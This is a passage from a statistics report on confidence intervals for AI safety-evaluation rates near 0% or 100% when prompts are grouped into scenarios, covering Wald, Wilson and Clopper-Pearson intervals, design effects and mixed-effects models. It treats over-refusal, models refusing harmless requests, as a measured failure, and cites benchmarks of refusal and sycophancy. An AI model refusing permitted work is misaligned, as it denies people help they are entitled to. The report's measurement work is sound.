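# Confidence intervals for AI safety-evaluation rates near 0% or 100% when prompts are grouped in scenarios

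## Rates near the bounds and why ordinary error bars fail there

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model responds in a way its testers do not want. The testers send it a fixed set of requests, and a person, a list of rules or a second model grades each response. For harmful requests, the unwanted response is compliance. For harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as a question about medication doses, the unwanted response is a refusal, which the field calls over-refusal. The failure rate is the probability that a response is the unwanted one, and the pass rate is one minus the failure rate. Recent models rarely fail many of these tests, so published failure rates are often close to 0%, where the error bar that most people learn first in a statistics course is unreliable.

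Evaluation suites usually have three levels. A scenario is a situation or template, such as a user who works step by step toward an illegal purchase. A prompt is one wording of that scenario, and a run is one sampled response to that prompt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. A suite of 20 scenarios with 10 prompts each and five runs per prompt yields 1,000 graded responses. But the 50 responses within a scenario tend to agree because they share whatever makes that scenario easy or hard. A group of results that share a cause is called a cluster.

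Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published with the model in September, reports error bars for rates near the bounds but not for rates of exactly 0% or 100%. The test requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. On the claude.ai website, where the model works under standing instructions from the company, it gave a harmless response to 99.53% (± 0.08%) of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% (± 0.06%) of the harmless ones. Without those instructions it refused none of the harmless requests, and the card gives this rate as 0% with no error bar. The child-safety results for several earlier models are likewise given as 100% with no error bar. Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses to child-safety requests, again without the instructions, is 99.90% (± 0.15%), a range that extends past the maximum to 100.05%.

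Near a bound, the textbook formula can give a confidence interval that includes pass rates above 100%, which are impossible. It can also give a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. A rate of zero is possible in principle, but no finite test can establish it.

### Three intervals for independent trials

A confidence interval is a range that a fixed procedure computes from the data. The 95% in "95% confidence interval" describes the procedure, not the particular range. If testers repeated the whole evaluation many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges should contain the true rate. The share that actually do is the procedure's coverage. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people often take a confidence interval to mean that the true rate lies inside it with 95% probability. That interpretation applies to a Bayesian credible interval,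 which needs a model and a prior.

In this section, n is the number of trials, x is the number of failures, p̂ = x/n is the observed failure rate, and p is the true failure rate, either for these prompts alone or for the wider range of situations they represent. We assume for now that the trials are independent, meaning that once p is known, knowing the outcome of one trial doesn't help predict any other. We use z = 1.96, the number of standard errors that a 95% interval extends to each side under a normal distribution.

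The Wald interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The Wald interval rests on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title above), by which the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal distribution. Its formula calculates the standard error from p̂ itself. If there are no failures, p̂ and the standard error are both 0, and the interval shrinks to a point. If there are only a few, the interval can extend below zero. Bowyer and colleagues show that this happens whenever p̂ is smaller than 1/(1 + n/z²). Multiplying by n converts this threshold to a number of failures, which is always below four for a 95% interval. With 14 or more trials, a 95% Wald interval from one, two or three failures always includes impossible negative rates, and a larger suite does not help if the count of failures stays that low.

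Wilson's interval, from 1927, repairs this by changing where the standard error comes from. For every candidate value of p it asks whether the observed p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error that p would imply, and it keeps the candidates that pass. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

( x + z²/2 ) / ( n + z² ) ± z / ( n + z² ) × √( n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4 )

The centre moves from p̂ to a weighted average of p̂ and one half, roughly as if the testers had added two failures and two passes to their data. Both ends stay between 0 and 1. When x = 0, the interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.7% for 100 trials. So even with no failures observed, the width is positive and shrinks as trials accumulate, as it should.

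Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, drops the normal approximation altogether and works with the binomial distribution, the exact distribution of the number of failures in n independent trials. Its upper end is the value of p at which x or fewer failures would occur with a probability of only 2.5%; its lower end is the value at which x or more would occur with that same probability. In formulas:

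P( X ≤ x | upper end ) = 0.025 and P( X ≥ x | lower end ) = 0.025

When x = 0, the lower end is 0. Statistical software computes both ends as quantiles of a beta distribution. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage for any p, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary. Because x can take only whole values, coverage usually can't be exactly 95% for every p, and the method errs toward higher coverage.

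When there are no failures, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound has a simple formula. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, the bound is very nearly 3/n for all but the smallest n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Zero failures in 300 trials support the statement that the failure rate is below 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

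The rule of three puts all 5% of the error on the upper side, which suits someone who only wants to know how bad the rate could be. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts only 2.5% there, which raises the upper bound from about 3/n to about 3.7/n. Two correct reports of zero failures in the same evaluation can therefore give upper bounds that differ by almost a quarter, so a reader who compares bounds across evaluations has to check whether each one is one-sided or two-sided.

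### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Besides collapsing at zero failures, the Wald interval covers the true rate too rarely on average, even across ordinary rates. Bowyer and colleagues showed this by simulation. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often at smaller sizes.

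The bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many data sets drawn with replacement from the original one, also fell short. The problem is clearest when the original data set has no failures, because then none of the redrawn data sets can have any either. The Wilson interval stayed close to its stated level at every size. So did a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, but it had an advantage because the simulated rates were drawn from that same prior. When the researchers drew rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, though the excess shrank fairly quickly with more data. They recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval for independent questions and consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative.

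An average over all rates doesn't show how intervals perform near 0% or 100%, so Anglin (2026), *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, is more informative here. The paper studies the accuracy of text classifiers in social science, but the same arithmetic applies to any pass rate. Anglin fixed the true rate at six values from 0.5 to 0.95 and varied the sample size from 10 to 250. At a true rate of 0.95 and 20 trials, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 66% of the time, and so did the ordinary bootstrap interval. At 10 trials, Wald coverage was 40.1%. With a true pass rate of 0.95, the chance of ten passes in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and in each of those samples the Wald interval is the single point 100%, which excludes the true rate, so coverage can't exceed about 40%.

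The alternatives did far better in the same simulation. Wilson's lowest coverage was 89%, at 11 trials and a rate of 0.95, and most of its results were within 2.5 points of the target. Clopper-Pearson's coverage stayed at about 95% or above. Anglin prefers a third alternative, the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two failures and two passes to the data and then applies the Wald formula. Its coverage never fell below 92.5%, and it is easy to compute by hand. Like the Wald interval, though, it can extend past 0% or 100%. For no failures in 75 trials, it gives a range from −0.9% to 6.0%.

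Neither study concentrates on rates beyond 99%, where many safety results lie. Drawing rates uniformly puts only about 2% of them within one percentage point of 0% or 100%. The highest fixed rate that Bowyer and colleagues tested separately was 0.95, and Anglin's grid also stops there. For independent trials, one can calculate coverage beyond 99% directly by summing binomial probabilities. The table gives the coverage for a true failure rate of 0.1%.

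| Independent trials | Expected failures | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 92% | 98% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 80% | 97% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 93% | 96% | 98% |

Bowyer and colleagues accept that methods based on the central limit theorem are appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples. That is right for rates in the middle of the scale, but near a bound, the accuracy of these methods depends on the expected number of failures rather than the number of trials. A suite of 3,000 requests with a true failure rate of 0.1% has only three expected failures, so it behaves like a very small data set, and the Wald interval misses the true rate one time in five.

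The Wald and Wilson intervals also tend to miss in opposite directions. With 1,000 trials and a true rate of 0.1%, nearly all of Wald's misses occur when there are no failures, so the report gives 0% with no error bar and makes the model look better than it is. Wilson misses when there are three or more failures, which makes the model look worse than it is. Wilson's coverage can fall further at lower rates. If the true rate is 0.017%, a single failure in 1,000 trials puts the whole interval above it, and coverage drops to 84%. Someone who must guarantee at least 95% coverage at every possible rate should therefore use Clopper-Pearson. For most reporting, the choice between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson matters little, and much less than replacing Wald with either one.

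### Log-odds and intraclass correlation

Everything so far assumes independence, which results from the same scenario usually lack. The methods that relax the assumption need two more concepts.

The odds of failure are the probability of failure divided by the probability of passing, so a failure rate of 3% means odds of 3 to 97. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 1% about −4.6 and a rate of 0.1% about −6.9. The scale has no ends, so a model can shift the log-odds by any amount and still give a probability between 0 and 1. The scale also stretches the region near the bounds. A cut in the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% is about as large a step in log-odds as a cut from 50% to 9%. But a rate of exactly zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so a data set with no failures causes a different problem on this scale.

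The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how strongly results from the same cluster agree. It is the correlation between two results drawn from one cluster. Anglin uses an equivalent definition, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ICC = variance between clusters / ( variance between clusters + variance within clusters )

Suppose a model fails 5% of the time overall. If every scenario has the same 5% failure rate, the ICC is 0, and two prompts from one scenario are as informative as two prompts from different scenarios. If the model instead always fails in 5% of the scenarios and never fails in the rest, the ICC is 1, and any further prompts from a scenario add no information after the first. A formula that uses only the number of failures x and the number of prompts n returns the same interval in both cases.

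Real suites lie somewhere between. For example, the system card describes a new test of whether the model will assist influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion). Anthropic used each of the test's 16 scenarios to generate 10 conversations with a simulated user, so the 160 graded conversations cover 16 situations.

### Two data sets

We compare the methods on two small data sets, a published result with no failures and a constructed suite in which the failures bunch together.

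The published result comes from *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether 19 language models refuse legitimate requests in biological research. To check whether each model refuses anything at all before interpreting its refusals of legitimate work, the researchers added a positive control of 15 separate prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Each prompt asks for a procedure that would optimise a harmful property of a high-risk biological agent or toxin, with no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose.

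The researchers generated the 15 prompts from eight templates, one for each kind of protein-design task in the benchmark, by filling in a target's name, organism and class from database records. The rest of each template's text is generic. They selected 15 of 43 eligible records by cycling through the task types, which gives about two prompts per template. In this report's terms, the templates are the scenarios. Every model answered every prompt five times, giving 75 responses per model and 1,425 in all.

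A simple program graded a response as a refusal if it was empty or filtered, or if its first 600 characters contained a strong refusal phrase. On a sample of 150 responses from the main benchmark, the program's grades matched those of a panel of three judge models in 97.3% of cases. In all four disagreements the program had missed a hedged refusal, so these errors made models look slightly less safe than they were.

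Seven of the 19 models (four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20) each refused 75 times out of 75. Weidener and colleagues report this as 100% with a Wilson interval of 95.1% to 100%. They chose Wilson because its coverage holds up when proportions approach 0 or 1, and among binomial formulas it is clearly the right choice. A Wald interval would have had zero width, adding nothing to the 100% reported in the system card.

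Their benchmark for a well-aligned model is a refusal rate of at least 95%. They sort the models by the observed rate, but a reader might well conclude from the interval that all seven models meet the benchmark with confidence. The interval's lower limit is only a tenth of a percentage point above 95%, and it is that high only if the 75 responses are independent. The five runs per prompt and the shared templates are reasons to doubt that they are. Another is that, as they note, all of the Claude models' refusals in the positive control were content filtering by the infrastructure, not answers that the model wrote.

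The second data set is hypothetical. A suite has 20 scenarios with 10 prompts each, and each prompt is run once, giving 200 results. The model fails six times, a failure rate of 3%. Five of the failures are in one scenario and the sixth is in another. The next table gives the intervals for the failure rate in both data sets, assuming that all results are independent.

| 95% interval for the failure rate | Positive control, 0 of 75 | Constructed suite, 6 of 200 |
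|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 0.6% to 5.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 4.9% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 4.8% | 1.1% to 6.4% |

For the positive control, the rule of three gives a one-sided bound of 4.0%. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals are nearly the same in each column. With six failures, the Wald interval is no longer absurd, but both of its endpoints are too low.

In the constructed suite, the choice of formula matters much less than the assumption behind the whole column, which is that prompts fail independently. If the six failures fell at random among the 200 prompts, five or more would land in the same scenario about once in 86,000 tries. Five of them did share a scenario here, so something about that scenario makes the model fail, and the evaluation has found one weak spot and one isolated failure. Yet the Wilson interval is 1.4% to 6.4%, the same as if the six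 failures had come from six different scenarios.

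## First view: reduce the sample size, then use a binomial interval

The 200 results of the constructed suite carry less information than 200 independent results would, so the simplest correction is to reduce the sample size before computing a binomial interval. The testers first estimate how much the clustering inflates the variance of the failure rate, then divide the number of results by that factor. This gives the effective sample size, the number of independent results that would estimate the failure rate equally precisely. They then put the effective sample size and the original failure rate into the Wilson formula.

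The method comes from survey statistics. A household survey often interviews many people in each of a few neighbourhoods, and neighbours tend to resemble each other. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed a modified binomial interval for rare outcomes in such surveys. They applied it to HIV infection and cocaine use in national health surveys, where the rates are low, as failure rates are in safety tests.

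The main attraction of this method is that it assumes little. Scenarios must be independent of one another, but results within a scenario can depend on each other in any way. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of performance measures, one can estimate the variance from clustered data without modelling the dependence. The proof needs a large number of clusters and excludes rates of exactly 0% or 100%. Within those limits, the analyst doesn't have to specify how failure rates vary between scenarios, choose a prior or use random draws. The calculation fits in a spreadsheet, and two people with the same data get the same interval. The interval is also for the average rate, which is what a headline percentage estimates.

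### The design effect

Suppose a suite has k scenarios with B results each, so that n = kB, and count a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. Each result has variance p(1 − p). Two results from the same scenario have covariance ICC × p(1 − p), by the definition of a correlation, and two results from different scenarios have covariance zero. The variance of the observed failure rate is the sum of all these variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances. Each result also has B − 1 partners in its own scenario, which makes n(B − 1) covariances:

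Var(p̂) = [ n p(1 − p) + n(B − 1) × ICC × p(1 − p) ] / n²

= p(1 − p)/n × [ 1 + (B − 1) × ICC ]

The first factor is the variance for independent results. The second is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys in the 1960s:

design effect = 1 + (B − 1) × ICC

effective sample size = n / design effect

The design effect is 1 when the ICC is 0, which leaves the sample size unchanged, and B when the ICC is 1, which reduces the effective sample size to the number of scenarios. If scenarios differ in size, Anglin recommends using their average size to approximate B. The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 4 doubles the width of a Wald interval.

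The design effect increases with B, so even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* considers a survey of 30 clusters with 30 people each and a design effect of 2. Solving the formula for the ICC gives 1/29, or about 0.03, which is enough to halve the effective sample size from 900 to 450.

Under this formula, adding prompts to the same k scenarios raises the effective sample size toward k/ICC but never above it. With 20 scenarios and an ICC of 0.35, the limit is 57. Ten prompts per scenario already give an effective size of 48, and a hundred per scenario would raise it only to 56. Anglin makes the same point with interval widths, for 400 texts, a rate of 90% and an ICC of 0.1. The 95% interval extends 4.3 percentage points to each side when the texts are in clusters of 10, and 9.3 points when they are in clusters of 50.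 Spending money on new scenarios therefore usually improves precision more than spending it on new wordings of old ones.

### The clustered standard error

To use the design effect, testers need the ICC or some other estimate of the true variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought the usual estimate, the clustered standard error, into AI evaluation from the social sciences. The paper treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set of possible questions. When related questions enter the benchmark together, the groups are drawn independently, rather than the individual questions.

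Miller's formula adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error, where sᵢ is the result on prompt i:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − p̂)(sⱼ − p̂)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts in the same scenario. If one prompt's failure makes another's more likely, the products are positive on average and the standard error grows. If there is no such tendency, the products roughly cancel out. A quicker calculation gives the same standard error, apart from a negligible difference between n and n − 1. It starts with the difference, for each scenario, between the number of failures and the number that the overall rate predicts. Squaring these differences, adding them up, dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the standard error.

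Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, they were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test with only three or four questions per passage, clustering made little difference (0.51 against 0.46). Miller advises evaluators to report the number of clusters next to the number of questions, so that readers can see how much independent data a score is based on.

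In the constructed suite, the overall rate of 3% gives an expected 0.3 failures per scenario. The bad scenario had five failures, 4.7 more than expected. The scenario with the isolated failure was 0.7 above the expected count, and each of the other 18 was 0.3 below it. The squares of these differences add up to 22.09 + 0.49 + 18 × 0.09 = 24.2, and 91% of that sum comes from the bad scenario. Dividing the sum by 200² and taking the square root gives a clustered standard error of 2.5 points, compared with an ordinary standard error of 1.2 points.

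The ratio of the two variances gives a design effect of about 4.2, and solving the design-effect formula for the ICC gives about 0.35. The effective sample size is 200/4.2, or about 48, so the six clustered failures carry about as much information as 1.4 failures in 48 independent trials.

Miller's 95% interval is a Wald interval with the clustered standard error. For the constructed suite, it runs from −1.8% to 7.8%. Its width now accounts for the clustering, but its lower end is still impossible because a rate can't be negative.

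### The adjusted binomial interval

Using the effective sample size in a Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval solves both problems. The formulas stay the same, except that the effective sample size replaces n, and the observed rate times the effective sample size replaces the number of failures. This product is usually not a whole number (it might be 1.4, for example), but the formulas still work.

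One more correction is needed when there are few clusters. The clustered standard error is itself an estimate, and 20 scenarios do not determine it precisely. For a mean of normally distributed data, the standard remedy is to replace 1.96 by the corresponding value of the t distribution, which is larger when the variance estimate rests on fewer independent pieces of information. Here that number, the degrees of freedom, is the number of clusters minus one. Dean and Pagano's version, which dates from 2015, carries the remedy over to the effective sample size:

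adjusted effective size = effective size × ( z / t )²

For 20 scenarios, t with 19 degrees of freedom is 2.09, so the factor is 0.88 and the effective size falls from 48 to 42. The factor would be 0.95 with 50 scenarios and 0.5 with five. Graubard and Korn's original version uses the t value for n − 1 degrees of freedom instead of z in the numerator, which makes little difference with 200 results.

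| Interval for the constructed suite (6 failures in 200) | Sample size in the formula | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, assuming independence | 200 | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Wald with clustered standard error | 200 | −1.8% to 7.8% |
| Wilson with effective size | 48 | 0.7% to 12.3% |
| Wilson with Dean-Pagano adjustment | 42 | 0.6% to 13.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson with Korn-Graubard adjustment | 43 | 0.2% to 13.4% |

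Accounting for the clusters doubles the upper limit from 6.4% to about 13%. The clustered Wald interval has nearly the right width but is too low. It extends below zero, and a tester who cut it off there would report an upper limit of 7.8%, well below the 12% or 13% of the adjusted binomial intervals.

### Coverage in simulations

Anglin tested these intervals on simulated data that resemble an evaluation suite. The setting is a text classifier applied to texts by many different people, with people in the role of scenarios and texts in the role of prompts. Anglin created a population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. Each person had an individual probability that the classifier would label a text correctly, drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which makes the ICC about 0.1. Anglin then drew samples of 5 to 50 people, 1,000 times for each number,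 with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person. The adjusted intervals used an ICC estimated from each sample by analysis of variance, which compares the variation between people with the variation within them. (For the constructed suite, that estimator gives an ICC of 0.36, almost the same as the 0.35 above.)

With about 30 texts per person, the unadjusted Agresti-Coull interval contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. The design effect explains this low coverage. It is 4.2 with an ICC of 0.11 and 30 texts per person, so the true standard error is about twice the one in the formula. The interval is meant to extend 1.96 standard errors either side of its center, but it extends only 0.96 true standard errors, and a normal variable falls within 0.96 standard deviations of its mean 66% of the time. The constructed suite has the same design effect, so the confidence level of its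 unadjusted interval, 1.4% to 6.4%, may also be only about 65%.

The adjustments removed most of the error. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the Agresti-Coull interval had 93.0% coverage using the effective sample size alone and 94.7% after adding the degrees-of-freedom adjustment. The fully adjusted Wilson interval also had close to 95% coverage in both designs, but the Wald interval's coverage stayed below 95% even after adjustment for the ICC. Anglin recommends the fully adjusted formulas when clusters are large, though they gave wider intervals than the bootstrap methods when there were fewer than ten people.

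These results are encouraging, but the simulation never combined rare failures with strong clustering. With a 10% error rate, twenty people with 30 texts each produce about 60 errors, which is enough to estimate an ICC well. Twenty people with three texts each produce about six errors, as in the constructed suite, but the design effect is then only 1.2, so little correction is needed. Anglin acknowledges that the nested simulation covers only one rate and one ICC.

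Bowyer and colleagues got a less favourable result for clustered standard errors when they repeated their simulation with questions grouped into tasks. Each task had its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate, whose spread varied between simulated benchmarks. The implied ICC averages about 0.6, far above Anglin's 0.1. The clustered Wald interval covered the true rate too rarely when data were scarce, as did every method that ignored the clusters.

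They add that, to their knowledge, no "readily available" frequentist method (one that relies on coverage in repeated samples instead of a prior) could be applied to such data, so they use a Bayesian model. This is wrong, because survey statisticians already had such methods. Graubard and Korn's interval was 27 years old at the time, and Kott, Andersson and Nerman (2001), in *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data*, mention even then earlier suggestions for a Wilson-like interval for complex samples. Standard software offers both kinds. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* documents Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Agresti-Coull intervals with an effective sample size and either version of the degrees-of-freedom adjustment. By default, the procedure also caps the adjusted size at the actual number of results, in case the estimated design effect is too small by chance.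 In R, the function *svyciprop* computes Wilson and Korn-Graubard intervals for clustered surveys, and *clusterpci* computes a related score interval from the number of failures in each cluster.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that turns a table of evaluation results into intervals and significance tests. Its Wilson and Clopper-Pearson functions assume independence, and it offers only a bootstrap for clustered results. An evaluator who wants the adjusted Wilson interval has to use survey software or write a few lines of code.

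Bowyer and colleagues tested the Wilson interval only in the form that assumes independent data, so their simulation doesn't show how the adjusted interval would have performed. *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* (Franco, Little and colleagues, 2018) suggests that its coverage would have been better than the clustered Wald interval's, but still below 95% in some cases. The study simulated surveys with various cluster sizes, strata (separately sampled parts of the population) and sampling fractions, and compared the Wald interval with seven alternatives. When the design effect came from the usual variance estimate, all of the intervals covered the true proportion too rarely in clustered samples. The researchers then repeated the analysis with the true effective sample size, which is known only in a simulation. For intervals that work well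 on independent data, they traced most of the shortfall to error in estimating the effective sample size. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one with a uniform prior, and focus mainly on estimating the design effect better.

### Estimating the ICC from a handful of failures

One criticism of this method is that, in a safety suite, the ICC is estimated from very few failures. The constructed suite has six, five of them in one scenario. If one of those five had occurred in a scenario with no failures, the failure rate would still be 3%, but the estimated ICC would drop from 0.35 to 0.20, and Wilson's upper limit, before the degrees-of-freedom adjustment, would drop from 12.3% to 9.9%. If all six had occurred in the same scenario, the estimated ICC would be 0.54 and the upper limit 15.0%. If all six had occurred in different scenarios, the estimated ICC would be slightly negative.

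The interval does worse when a suite happens to contain no weak scenarios. Suppose one in 20 scenarios is weak, and the model fails 60% of the prompts in weak scenarios and 0.5% of the prompts elsewhere. The average failure rate is then 3.5% and the ICC is about 0.5. A random suite of 20 scenarios contains no weak one 36% of the time. In about three quarters of those suites, at most one of the 200 prompts fails. A single failure gives no evidence of clustering, and the adjusted Wilson interval then has an upper limit of 2.9%, which is below the true rate. (With no failures, the clustered standard error is zero and the design effect is undefined, so this case needs separate treatment.) These suites alone make the interval miss the true rate about 26% of the time, so its coverage is at most 74%. No degrees-of-freedom adjustment can prevent this, because the adjustment multiplies an effective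 sample size that is already far too large.

Defenders of the method can reply that testers can borrow the ICC from earlier suites, as survey planners routinely do from earlier studies. *Sample size calculation for prevalence studies using Scalex and ScalaR calculators* advises researchers to take the design effect from earlier similar studies where these report it. For evaluation suites, the ICC is better to borrow because the design effect also depends on the number of prompts per scenario. In the example of the missed weak spots, a tester who knew from earlier suites that the ICC was about 0.5 would use an effective sample size of 36. One failure in 200 would then give an upper limit of about 10%, and the interval would contain the true rate.

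Franco and colleagues provide some support for this kind of pooling. They assumed that the ICC was the same in every stratum of a survey and estimated it from all the strata together. They considered this assumption unrealistically simple, but it improved coverage more than the Korn-Graubard or Dean-Pagano adjustment did, because the pooled estimate varied less from sample to sample. An evaluator could likewise estimate one ICC across all policy areas of a suite, or across several models tested on it.

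Few ICCs have been published for AI evaluations, but Miller's standard errors and cluster counts imply values of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. These benchmarks test reading and mathematics, where models typically fail more often than on safety tests, and an ICC measured at one failure rate may not hold at another. If scenarios differ by the same amount in log-odds, the ICC is smaller where failures are rarer, so a value borrowed from these benchmarks would tend to make the interval too wide. However, a model that fails often in a few scenarios and rarely in the rest can still have a high ICC at a low overall failure rate, as in the example above. The safest source is therefore an earlier run of a similar safety suite with a similar failure rate and enough failures to estimate the ICC well.

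Where no such source exists, testers can report the interval for a range of assumed ICCs. The table does this for the constructed suite with the Wilson interval. It omits the degrees-of-freedom adjustment because the ICC is assumed here, and the adjustment allows for error in a variance estimated from the 20 scenarios. Stata's *prtest*, a test for proportions, already accepts an assumed ICC for clustered data.

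| Assumed ICC | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 1.1% to 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 71 | 0.9% to 9.9% |
| 0.35 | 4.15 | 48 | 0.7% to 12.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 0.6% to 14.4% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 20 | 0.4% to 20.8% |

Such a table shows which claims depend on the ICC. A developer can show that the failure rate is below 15% for any ICC up to 0.5. To show that it is below 10%, the developer would also have to argue that the ICC is no higher than 0.2, and six failures are too few to support that.

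## Second view: model the scenarios with a mixed-effects logistic regression

A mixed-effects logistic model describes the clustering directly by giving each scenario its own failure rate. It estimates the overall level of failure and the spread between scenarios together, whereas the effective sample size method reduces clustering to one number and then uses it to correct the interval.

### The model and its fitting

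The model works on the log-odds scale, where even rates near 0% have room to vary. For any prompt in scenario i,

log-odds of failure = β + uᵢ

All scenarios share the intercept β, and each scenario i has its own random shift uᵢ. The model assumes that these shifts come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Given the shift, prompts in the same scenario fail independently, so their outcomes are correlated only because they share that shift. With σ = 2, a scenario whose shift is one standard deviation above zero has e² ≈ 7.4 times the odds of failure of a scenario whose shift is zero.

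If testers run each prompt several times, they can add a second normal shift for prompt j of scenario i:

log-odds of failure = β + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ

The constructed suite has only one run per prompt, so we can't estimate from its data how much the prompt shifts vary. The model for this suite can therefore include only the scenario shift.

Nobody observes the shifts, so the likelihood has to average over them. For a scenario with x failures in B prompts, the calculation takes a possible shift u, finds the probability of those results given u, weights it by the normal density f(u), and integrates over all values of u. The likelihood of the whole suite is the product over scenarios:

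L(β, σ) = ∏ ∫ p(u)ˣ (1 − p(u))^(B − x) f(u) du, where p(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β − u))

Fitting the model means finding the β and σ that maximize L. The integral in L has no closed form, so software approximates it. Quadrature replaces the integral with a weighted sum of the integrand's values at several points, and adaptive quadrature places those points around the peak of each scenario's integrand. The Laplace approximation uses only the peak, and replaces the integrand with a normal curve that has the same height and curvature there.

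The Laplace approximation is fast but least reliable for the kind of data that safety suites produce. *A reproducible, diagnostic-guided hybrid Laplace workflow for generalized linear mixed models* (Hamasha, 2026) warns that its accuracy can deteriorate when outcomes are sparse or clusters carry little information. In simulations with binary results in small clusters, *Exact Gradient Evaluation for Adaptive Quadrature Approximate Marginal Likelihood in Mixed Models* (2023) found that the approximation gave badly biased estimates and confidence intervals with very poor coverage. Both problems shrank with more quadrature points. The approximation works well when the logarithm of the integrand is nearly quadratic, as in an example that *Asymptotics of numerical integration for two-level mixed models* (2022) takes from earlier work.

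A scenario with no failures is far from that case. Its integrand peaks near a shift of zero, where failures are so rare that the curve looks like the normal density. The Laplace approximation is based on the curve near this peak, so it misses the drop on the right, where large shifts would have produced failures. For the constructed suite, at the best-fitting values of β and σ, the integral for a scenario with no failures in ten prompts is 0.90, and the Laplace approximation gives 0.97. Over the 18 such scenarios, the error multiplies to a factor of four. The error also varies with β and σ, so it changes the estimates.

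The popular R routine glmer uses the Laplace approximation unless the analyst asks for more quadrature points. Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2022) point out in *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression* that glmer offers adaptive quadrature only for a single random shift. An analyst who adds a prompt shift to the scenario shift can therefore use only the Laplace approximation in glmer.

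Fitting the model to the constructed suite with accurate integration gives β ≈ −7.9 and σ ≈ 3.7. The log-likelihood is 8.8 higher than for a model with σ = 0, which is strong evidence that the scenarios differ.

### What the model adds

The mixed model estimates a rate for each scenario as well as the overall rate. It pulls each scenario's observed rate toward the rates of the others, and pulls harder where the scenario's own data are less informative. In the constructed suite, the scenario with five failures in ten moves from 50% to 45%, the scenario with one failure from 10% to 7%, and the 18 scenarios with none from 0% to 0.5%.

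The fitted standard deviations also show at which level the variation arises, whether between scenarios, between wordings or between runs. *Talked Out of the Truth*, a study of how multimodal models give in to pressure from users, is a typical case. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) estimates a standard deviation of 1.66 between test items and puts their share of the variance at 45%. That share comes from the formula

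latent ICC = σ² / (σ² + 3.29)

where 3.29, or π²/3, is the variance of a standard logistic distribution. It measures correlation on an unobserved log-odds scale, and it is not the ICC that belongs in the design effect. With β = −5 and σ = 2, the latent ICC is 0.55, but the correlation between two actual results from the same scenario is only 0.19. Near the bounds, an analyst who copies the latent figure from software output into the design-effect formula will overcorrect heavily.

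The regression can include further terms for known differences between requests, such as language or policy area. It can also represent overlapping groups, which a single design effect cannot. If a suite tests every scenario in seven languages, two results may share a scenario, a language, both or neither, and the regression can include a random shift for each scenario and another for each language. Statisticians call these crossed effects. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to users with delusions or in distress, includes separate random intercepts for the persona and for the conversation.

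### NIST's comparison of methods

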